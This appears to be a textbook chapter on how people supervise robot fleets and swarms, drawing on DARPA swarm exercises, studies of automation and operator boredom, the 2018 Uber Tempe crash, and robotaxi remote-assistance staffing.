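An operator who controls robots one at a time has time for only about ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve, and the drone pilots in the fleet tests struggled with more than ten. Yet in November 2021, at a US Army training site at Fort Campbell, two teams each had one person direct a swarm of roughly a hundred vehicles or more. This was possible mainly because most commands went to groups of vehicles, and software and other people handled many of the problems.

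### How effort grows with the number of robots

Command complexity describes how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*, using notation from computer science. O(1) effort stays the same however many robots there are, O(*n*) effort grows in proportion to their number, and O(>*n*) effort grows faster because the operator also has to coordinate the robots with each other.

Suppose an operator uses a fleet of *n* drones to look for people stranded on roofs in a flooded town. If the software can divide up the town, she draws a boundary around it and presses "search", which takes 30 seconds for any number of drones. If she has to send each drone to a street herself, she needs 10 seconds per drone. If the drones also can't avoid each other, she has to check every pair of routes for a possible collision. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each takes her 2 seconds.

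| What the operator does | Order | 10 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one command to the whole group | O(1) | 30 s | 30 s |
| Sends each drone to a street | O(*n*) | 100 s | 1,000 s, or 17 minutes |
| Checks every pair of routes | O(>*n*) | 90 s | 9,900 s, or 2¾ hours |

With ten drones, all three jobs take less than two minutes, so a designer who tests only a small team could easily miss the difference between them. Taranta and colleagues give a physical example of the last kind, taken from Michael Lewis and colleagues. Two vehicles push a box by its corners, and the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and keep it straight.

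Group commands can also raise fan-out. If a drone can work alone for 300 seconds (NT) and a command takes 30 seconds (IT), the formula NT/IT + 1 gives 11 drones. If each command goes to a group of ten, it gives 11 groups, or 110 drones.

However, this assumes that no drone needs individual help. If each of 100 drones needs 10 seconds of attention once an hour, the operator spends 28% of her time helping them, which is manageable. If each needs it every ten minutes, helping them would take 167% of her time. Giving commands is now O(1), but dealing with faults is still O(*n*). A large swarm therefore needs very reliable robots, a mission that can continue without the broken ones, or other people to fix them.

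### Calling plays

A play is a named tactic that an operator selects from a library and adjusts, much as a sports captain calls a move the team has practised. The operator specifies the details that matter for the task, such as which building to inspect, and the software determines the rest.

For example, one of the Fort Campbell teams had a play for inspecting the outside of a building, which *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes. With one command, the operator sent out four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. If the operator hadn't named any vehicles, a program called the dispatcher picked the nearest free ones with the right cameras. Each drone then planned its own route, flew above the rooftops to the building, and descended to inspect its side.

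The main experiments on plays used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. Raja Parasuraman, who had helped develop the four-stage model of automation, published three of them with colleagues in 2005. One person supervised up to eight robots and, depending on the experiment, could call plays, set points for the robots to visit, or do both.

In the first experiment, plays helped people win more often and finish sooner when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they had both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight robots.

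The last result should concern swarm designers, because a flexible interface gives the operator more ways to respond but also makes her choose between them, and with more robots she may not have time. The RoboFlag results show that plays can help one person run a small team, but no participant had more than eight robots, so they don't show that the same person could run a hundred.

### When a new command comes too soon

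An operator can wait too long to return to a single robot, past its neglect time, but with a swarm she can also intervene too early. Robots that coordinate with their neighbours need time to settle after each command, and sending another before then can worsen the swarm's performance. Researchers call this neglect benevolence because the swarm benefits from being left alone for a while.

Suppose a flock of drones is flying north, with each drone's heading within 10 degrees of north. The operator tells the flock to turn east, then immediately decides it should go south instead. Each drone turns at 10 degrees per second in whichever direction is shorter. If she sends the new command at once, the drones pointing slightly west of north turn left and the others turn right. All of them face south within 18 seconds, but the flock has split in two. If it takes 40 seconds to regroup, the change takes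 58 seconds in total.

If she waits two seconds, every drone has turned 20 degrees towards the east. They all turn right when the new command arrives, and the last one faces south 17 seconds later. The change takes 19 seconds in total, 39 seconds less than without the wait. By ten seconds, every drone is facing east, and waiting any longer has no benefit.

Suppose the operator waits for time *t* before intervening, and the swarm then needs time *S*(*t*) to reach the new goal. The best time to intervene minimises *t* + *S*(*t*). If a single robot is driving the wrong way, *S* usually grows as she waits, so she should act at once. For a swarm, *S* may fall sharply at first, so waiting can reduce the total time.

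Phillip Walker and colleagues introduced the term in 2012, in an experiment in which people guided a simulated swarm to find targets, sometimes with delayed feedback. They found evidence that giving the swarm time to settle helped, and that operators took advantage of this in two equally successful ways. A 2015 experiment by Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues tested the timing more directly. Participants had to redirect a swarm to a new formation while it was still moving into another, and the researchers compared the timing of each command with the best time, which they could calculate. Participants learned to get close to the best time. They did better with a display of the quantities the robots were trying to agree on, which would be the headings in the flock example.

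An operator who can only see where the drones are may therefore be unable to tell whether the swarm has settled. Both experiments used simulated swarms with fairly simple rules, and nobody can calculate the best moment to intervene with a hundred vehicles in a real town. A designer could at least show the operator how far the swarm is from agreement and warn her before she interrupts it. She should be able to override the warning, because she may need to prevent a collision before the swarm settles.

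### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

The Fort Campbell exercise was the last in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Teams had to search a mock town with swarms of small air and ground vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one of the two teams and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

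The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a building with no view of the swarm. The headset showed a model of the town with a symbol for each vehicle. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan made up of plays, which the commander could start in phases. As reports came in, the commander called more plays. Printed codes around the town stood for clues, bombs, civilians and hostile people. Some could "neutralise" a vehicle that came too close, and the vehicle then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

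To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these recordings into scores for different kinds of workload, and an overall score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, made about every five seconds, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The team reports 3.2%, which is the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones.

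That half hour was spread unevenly. On 16 November, visitors came to watch and the commander had to get every vehicle moving at once. During the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% for the rest of it. Because of the audience, the commander started giving blocked vehicles new commands early, instead of letting them resolve the blockage on their own as usual. Operators under pressure may find it especially hard to leave a swarm alone when they should.

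The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The mobile network kept failing while the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, so the faults can explain the overload but the size of the swarm can't. One commander also described feeling "red lined" when the automatic choice of vehicles couldn't be trusted. It might have picked real drones when only simulated ones were supposed to fly, which could have endangered people in the launch area. The commander had to pick vehicles one by one, so the work again grew with the number of vehicles, as O(*n*) instead of O(1).

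### How far the "yes" goes

Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, but not how long a soldier or firefighter would need to reach that level, or whether most could. Having thousands of estimates doesn't help, because they all come from these two people.

The estimates also have large gaps. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues never measured visual workload. They used a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, however much the commander had to look at. One commander thought visual work contributed more to the overall load than anything else. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled in missing readings with random values around the average. The networks also came from earlier work on supervising one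 aircraft.

Some of these problems may have made the work look harder than it was. Stress raises heart rate, which seems to have inflated the scores for physical work, and the commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. The estimates still tended to rise when the commander had more to do, so they are useful for finding the difficult moments. The 3.1% is much less certain because it depends on a fixed threshold and on the values used to fill the gaps.

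The swarm also contained fewer working robots than the title suggests. On 16 November, the team had 91 physical vehicles. It used 74 of them while the visitors were there, then added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones, but they weren't all working at the same time. Many physical vehicles were soon neutralised, and others were blocked or waiting for a battery. Simulated vehicles were easier to manage because they carried out their tasks automatically and never got blocked. On 18 November, the team had 140 physical vehicles ready, but two commanders shared the swarm. Four of the twelve shifts with workload data took place in a hotel conference room with no physical vehicles because of rain.

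The "single human" was also part of a crew. A colleague chose which plans and plays to issue, and the commander checked these instructions and carried them out. Someone else set up the dispatcher and its network connection. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field. Once enough neutralised drones had landed, a person acting as the medic walked through the launch area to revive them. Others changed the batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If all 81 drones had flown continuously on 15-minute batteries, the crew would have had to change 324 batteries an hour.

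Launch space also limited the size of the swarm. Brown and Adams report that the team had planned a fleet of 250 vehicles but ended up with 183. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so vehicles had to stand five metres apart in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately kept small. Drones blocked each other as they took off and landed, and a blocked drone drained its battery by hovering while it looked for another route. Earlier research that they cite found that adding robots to a swarm at first increases the total work done, even though each robot does less, but eventually reduces it. Even a commander with time to spare might therefore do better with fewer drones.

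The exercise shows that an expert with a prepared plan and a crew on the ground can usefully command several dozen physical vehicles at once, usually without signs of overload. This is well above the limits found when people controlled robots individually. But the exercise doesn't show that one person could run a hundred real robots alone, or that a search team could replace most of its staff with a swarm.

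### The second team's swarm

At the same exercise, the other OFFSET team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, had one person control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues say this demonstrates that one operator can control over 150 vehicles.

The two teams' systems broke down commands in a similar way. In Taranta and colleagues' system, a play such as an overhead scan divided an area into regions and assigned drones to them. Each drone received simple instructions, such as "move to this point", and its own software handled navigation and obstacles. But their operator drew gestures on a map instead of pointing at menus in virtual reality, and their vehicles passed messages directly to each other. The first team's vehicles communicated through a central mobile network, and its failures had caused much of the team's commanders' trouble.

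Taranta and colleagues are more explicit about the other people involved. Over several exercises, their team settled on five roles, based partly on how much one person could handle. A swarm commander decided on the mission plan, and the operator turned it into plays. A health engineer monitored the network and diagnosed faulty vehicles. A field operations officer organised launches, recovery and safety, and support staff did the physical work. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer support staff as the technology improves.

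With just one person in each role, 174 vehicles would mean about 35 per person, and the actual number was lower because field support was a team. The ratio of 174 to one is useful for designing the operator's screen, but a manager working out the cost of a swarm needs the number of vehicles per person across the whole crew. The health engineer's job also confirms the problem with O(*n*) faults. The operator could concentrate on the group because someone else was looking after individual vehicles.

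### Four robots underground

In another DARPA competition, the Subterranean Challenge, robots explored tunnels, city infrastructure and caves, looking for objects such as backpacks and phones. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. Only one person, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were inside. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, a technical overview from 2022, this rule was meant to minimise intervention and push teams towards more autonomy.

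Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) write in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* that the early design by MARBLE, a team led by the University of Colorado Boulder, allowed very limited human interaction and put the robots' reports through a rigid process. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that some reports gave the wrong type of object or the wrong place. The team then let the supervisor correct reports before submitting them. It also added manual goals, which let the supervisor send a robot to an interesting spot, and joystick control, which was sometimes the only way to free a robot.

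In the early events, 8 of the team's 17 successful reports originally gave the wrong location and scored only because the supervisor corrected them. The cause was a small error in measuring which way a robot was facing at the entrance. The resulting location error grows with distance. An error of four degrees puts an object 100 metres away about seven metres from its true position, which is enough to lose the point. A robot can't easily detect this error because everything on its map is shifted in the same way, but the supervisor could compare the reports with other information and move them.

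By the final event, MARBLE had four robots, two with wheels and two with legs. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes them as completely autonomous apart from their launches and five joystick interventions.

| Intervention | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a legged robot into a narrow cave corridor | 240 s | Succeeded |
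| Steer a legged robot through fog | 598 s | Succeeded |
| Keep a wheeled robot away from the exit | 24 s | Done as a precaution |
| Steer a legged robot down some stairs | 200 s | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
| Keep a wheeled robot away from the exit | 21 s | Done as a precaution |

The supervisor intervened only five times, but was steering one of the robots for 18 minutes, or 30% of the one-hour run. Such long interventions were possible because the other robots could keep exploring without help.

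Two of the interventions, getting through the corridor and getting through the fog, together led to eight of the team's 18 points. The paper's text and table disagree about which led to six and which to two. The robot couldn't plan a path through the fog, but the supervisor could see enough on its video to drive it to the other side, where it went back to exploring by itself.

The supervisor also found five objects that the robots' detection software had missed, four on live video and the fifth in stored images checked near the end. The team hadn't planned to send live video, but its network was flexible enough to add it. The supervisor didn't catch every error, though. Of the 34 reports the team submitted, 11 were too far from the object to score and five were false alarms.

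MARBLE came third, so its results don't show how much autonomy the best team would have used. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, 2022) describes another leading team, whose supervisor had control options ranging from a joystick to full autonomy. The team got its best results from "directed autonomy", in which the robots worked by themselves and software shared out the tasks.

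Biggie and colleagues used only four robots so that the supervisor could follow what each was doing. The OFFSET commanders didn't have to identify objects from pictures, because the vehicles could easily read the printed codes. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition or live video could increase the commander's workload. MARBLE's four robots produced 34 submitted reports in an hour. At the same rate, 100 robots would produce 850, and the supervisor would have about four seconds to check each one.

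## Checking that the supervisor can still step in

A supervisor with 850 reports an hour to check has far too much to do, while someone who watches one very reliable robot may do nothing for hours and then have to take over within seconds. The formulas for fan-out and queues assume that a person who turns to a robot can help it. Designers have to test that assumption when the supervisor rarely acts.

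### How automation removes the practice it relies on

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies to any robot whose supervisor has to take over when it fails.

Her first premise is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

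But by then her skill may have faded. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has long only watched a computer control the process may control it like a beginner again. If the readings swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction caused it.

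Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of her day relied on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have this background.

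The supervisor may struggle to keep up just by watching. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happened there. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy a number without noticing what it is. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

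Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. It matters most for machines such as aircraft, which somebody has to keep under control while working out what is wrong. If something goes wrong with the search robot from the smoke alarm example, it can stop in the corridor while the operator spends ten minutes finding out why. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Nearly 30 years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for places where the same problems persisted.

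### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when a supervisor has to take over from a machine. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept.

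Fading skills, wandering attention and poorer feedback could all contribute to such a loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lower awareness was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, someone can look at the right screen the whole time and still be slow to take over. A person can also become passive within a single shift, whereas the fading of skills that worried Bainbridge takes months.

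Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. An alarm on a drone helps the pilot detect a failure, but the pilot still has to find out where the drone is, what it was doing and what is near it. In the meta-analysis of automation levels, the evidence for lost awareness was only just statistically significant.

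### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied supervisors who had very little work. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets and tracked them largely by themselves, while the person identified targets and approved attacks. The software prompted the person for a decision about the vehicles' plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants sat three to a room and could read, talk or use their phones.

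The mission required less than five minutes of work in four hours, or about 2% of the session. Participants spent 27 minutes (11%) using the controls because they gave themselves extra work, such as additional searches. All three groups were about equally busy, however often the software prompted them for a decision. Busier participants found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking, apparently because their changes interrupted the automatic plan.

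Videos showed that participants gave the screen their full attention 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and ignored it the remaining 44%. Full attention declined from the start of the session and levelled off in the third hour.

According to MIT News, the person with the highest score also paid the most attention. But Cummings and colleagues found that the second-best participant, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for almost a third of the session. He spent two hours debating politics with someone else in the room, turning back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

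Despite these results, distraction can be dangerous when a supervisor has to act quickly. Turning back 42 times an hour means checking about every 86 seconds, which is frequent enough if a target can wait a minute or two. If the vehicle may hit something in five seconds, the next check will probably come too late.

### A time budget for taking over

To find out which failures a supervisor can handle, a designer can apply the earlier condition that the signal delay plus her response time must fit within the time available, *D*. The response time has four parts: noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. For a moving vehicle, *D* must also leave room to brake. If the vehicle is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *s* and can slow down at a rate *a*, then

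*D* = *s*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

A vehicle travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) covers 65 metres in 5 seconds. If it can brake at 6.5 metres per second squared, it needs 13 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1 second at its original speed. It must therefore start braking within 4 seconds to avoid hitting an obstacle 65 metres ahead. The times in the table are invented.

| | In the vehicle, watching the road | Remote, watching this vehicle | Remote, busy with another vehicle |
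|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | 0 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Notice | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Understand | 1 s | 1.5 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Act | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 10 s |
| Distance needed, including braking | 45.5 m | 58.5 m | 143 m |

The first two supervisors can stop the vehicle in time, but the third is still working out what is happening when the vehicle hits the obstacle.

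The person in the vehicle has only 1.5 seconds to spare, so it matters how long she looks away. Suppose she looks away for 5 seconds out of every 15, and no alarm sounds. She will respond too late to any hazard that appears in the first 3.5 of those 5 seconds, which is 23% of all hazards if they appear at random. Her average response time would still be 3.3 seconds, within the 4 seconds available. A designer should therefore measure how many responses are late, because an acceptable average can include late ones.

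By this calculation, the supervisor can't help with several kinds of failure. If something appears 20 metres ahead, she has half a second, which is too short even if she is watching. If the software misses a hazard, it can't raise an alarm, so only someone who is already watching can help. The busy remote supervisor can't prevent any collision that requires braking within 10 seconds. She can help with problems that the vehicle detects well in advance, or after it has stopped safely. Bainbridge similarly concluded that failures in industrial plants that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

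Some difficult places are predictable. In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) consider a vehicle that needs a remote driver at roundabouts. The operator has to start paying attention before the vehicle arrives, so that she understands the situation when she takes control. With the times in the table, the busy supervisor would need a call at least 143 metres before the roundabout. Nickerson and Skiena also cite a study in which remote driving interventions lasted 161 seconds on average. In that time, any other vehicle she was supposed to be watching would travel about 2 kilometres at 13 metres per second.

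### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
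| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph (20 m/s) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
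| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. In an emergency, the car therefore relied mainly on its operator, who would get no immediate alert.

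Even an immediate alert when the car recognised the emergency would have come too late for the operator to stop before hitting the woman. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, braking had to start about 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached her. A person had about 4.5 seconds to start braking when the car first detected her, but only a tenth of a second when it recognised the emergency.

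The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The calculation supports this conclusion only if the operator saw the woman before the software recognised the danger.

The operator lost time mostly in noticing that she had to act, and a test that measured only her response to alerts would probably have missed this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was switching out of self-driving mode, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, she began to steer about a second after looking up. Both times, she responded fairly quickly once she knew she had to.

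She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same section of road during an earlier loop. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since its last handover, so Bainbridge's half hour is not a safe limit for someone with a phone.

Uber could have found this out from the video it recorded of its operators, but it rarely checked the footage. It had also removed the second operator who used to ride in each car. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

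The website Visual Expert criticises this division of blame, arguing that people naturally become less vigilant when they passively monitor reliable automation, so they can't be expected to respond as quickly as ordinary drivers. That is a good argument against relying on a lone supervisor, but streaming a show while on duty goes beyond an ordinary lapse of attention. For someone designing a test programme, the missing safeguards matter more than the dispute about the main cause, because replacing the operator would not have changed the design.

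### Measuring whether someone is ready

No single measure shows whether a supervisor can take over. The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap and easy to use. But people complete it after the task, so it may miss three minutes of overload in an otherwise quiet hour. A low score also doesn't mean the person is ready to take over, since a bored supervisor may report very little workload.

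Giving the supervisor a second task, like the arithmetic in Crandall's driving experiments, measures how much attention she has to spare while she works. But if she is bored, the extra task may keep her alert and make the real job look safer than it is.

Xu and colleagues froze a simulation to ask drone pilots questions, which tests knowledge directly. But nobody can freeze a real vehicle in traffic, and the questions may teach people what to look for next time. The results can also be imprecise. Three pauses with ten questions each give 30 answers, and if the operator gets 70% right, the standard error is about eight percentage points. A display that raised her true score to 75% could easily seem to make no difference. And an operator who knows where a vehicle is may still be unable to steer it.

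Heart rate, brain activity and pupil size can give continuous estimates of a supervisor's state without interrupting the work. Researchers at WPI (Worcester Polytechnic Institute) are studying whether such signals can detect attention states in long, quiet jobs. But the same signal can have several causes. Stress, for example, inflated the physical workload scores of the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. A gaze tracker could have detected that the Tempe operator was looking down, but it can't detect whether someone watching the road understands what she sees.

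The most direct test is to inject a failure and see whether the supervisor handles it, which covers every step from noticing the failure to acting on it. The test should include failures that trigger no alert and come after a long quiet period. It can be run in a simulator, where a late response hurts nobody.

Injected failures also have limits. A supervisor who knows a test is coming will watch more closely, and after the first failure she will expect another. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting the system.

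Designers also need enough tests to show that late responses are rare. If 30 people each face one surprise failure and all respond in time, the true rate of late responses could still be nearly 10%. (If it were 10%, the chance of seeing no late response in 30 independent tests would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.) To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, a designer would need about 300 tests without a late response. For a very dangerous failure, building an automatic response may be cheaper than running enough tests.

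### When the number of robots changes

Workload can also depend on what the supervisor was doing just before. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on this, with 34 participants in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

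The first experiment had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones. Participants generally rated the workload for a given swarm size the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease, than when the size had not changed. For example, a swarm of ten tended to seem harder if the previous one had twelve drones than if it had eight.

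The second experiment had 18 participants and used swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes in swarm size of up to 16 drones. The pattern was still partly visible with changes of four drones. With changes of eight or more, the workload differences disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think that some of the earlier workload persists after a small decrease, while a large change makes the operator start afresh.

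A simpler explanation may be that people give a rating close to their previous one when a swarm looks much like the last, and think again only after a large change. The paper also reports averages and standard errors without significance tests, and many of the differences were small.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might use large changes to "shock" operators out of their leftover workload. That seems premature, because large increases reduced accuracy and made some participants say they felt panicked. Spotting a vanished drone is also a poor stand-in for supervising a real swarm, since software could often report the loss automatically. The researchers acknowledge this and say operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. For now, the study gives designers a reason to test changes in team size as well as fixed sizes.

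### Too much trust and too little

Trust affects how closely a supervisor watches. Suppose a robot's software fails once every 500 hours. A supervisor working eight-hour shifts five days a week would see a failure about every three months. Each shift without a failure makes watching seem unnecessary, so reliable software can lead even a supervisor who starts out careful to over-trust it.

Trusting automation too little also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

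Asking people how much they trust a robot doesn't show whether their level of trust is appropriate. A better test is to compare which of the robot's proposals they accept with which were right. If a robot makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong, the test counts how many of those 50 people accept and how many of the other 950 they reject.

| | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Wrong proposals accepted |
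|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 8 | 2 | 42 |
| Operator B | 45 | 255 | 5 |

Operator A trusts the robot too much and lets most of its errors through. Operator B catches nearly all of them but rejects more than a quarter of the good proposals. Whether A or B is worse depends on how much harm an error does compared with a delay. The designer needs to know which proposals were wrong, so this test works best with injected errors.

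### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Fifteen minutes would take up about 3% of an eight-hour shift. Where that isn't practical, she recommends a simulator. A very simple one can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should cover general problem-solving strategies. She supports these recommendations with research on skills and training but does not report a trial of them all together. The training could also be expensive, since the most reliable systems may need the most of it because they give operators the least practice.

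Rotating duties would keep anyone from watching for too long, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cummings and colleagues found that attention declined over a session, but they did not test whether changing jobs would restore it. Each new supervisor also needs time to understand the situation. If people rotate every 30 minutes and overlap for 15, the job takes 50% more staff time. Short handovers may avoid the extra staff time, but then the new supervisor knows little in her first few minutes.

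In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to copy the habits of the participant in the earlier boredom experiment who did well despite being distracted. (They say he was distracted for 45% of the session, more than the published figure of almost a third.) Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes sounded at a varying rate to prompt the students to look at the screen.

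The chimes did not significantly change performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so most had little need of a reminder, and some found it confusing. The most distracted student scored lower with the chimes than without them. The researchers thought the chimes helped him because he scored above average with them and below average without them. He had the chimes in his first session, and one person's results can't separate their effect from that of practice.

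Giving supervisors more of the work might keep them better informed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999) examines intermediate levels of automation for this reason, and Endsley and Kiris's results support keeping people actively involved. But the work has to be useful. In the boredom experiment, extra activity improved the search but made the automatic tracking worse.

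*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to remedies such as training, procedures, design and more automation, any of which can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Bainbridge gave an early example in which companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't fit. Designers should therefore repeat the takeover test after adding a remedy.

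After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes began to address the weaknesses in oversight, though a crash investigation can't measure how many future crashes they would prevent. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again and let its own system brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. The evidence for Volvo's braking is more direct. The British research group Thatcham recreated the crash on a test track, using a standard car of the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car braked automatically and either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

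## Staffing fleets that work in public: robotaxis, drones and delivery robots

After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in every test car. In February 2026, Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had about 70 people on duty at any time to help 3,000 cars. Unlike the Tempe operator, they answer questions sent by cars that drive themselves, and a car that gets no answer can usually wait. Whether 70 people are enough depends mainly on how many cars need help at once and what those cars block while they wait.

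### Monitors, remote drivers and remote assistants

A monitor sits in the car, watches the road constantly and can brake at once. At Level 2 of the driving automation scale set by the engineering body SAE, software steers and controls the speed, but a driver has to supervise it continuously. Tesla (2026) classifies the cars in its Californian ride service as Level 2 in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The service therefore needs a driver for every car, however many remote staff Tesla employs. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) adds that Tesla doesn't report to the commission how often these cars get stuck.

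A remote driver steers from a distance and can drive only one vehicle at a time, whereas a remote assistant advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In early 2026, seven US companies answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. At one of them, the driverless lorry company Aurora (2026), specialists might help a lorry deal with an unusual road closure, but they can't steer or brake. The lorry acts on their advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

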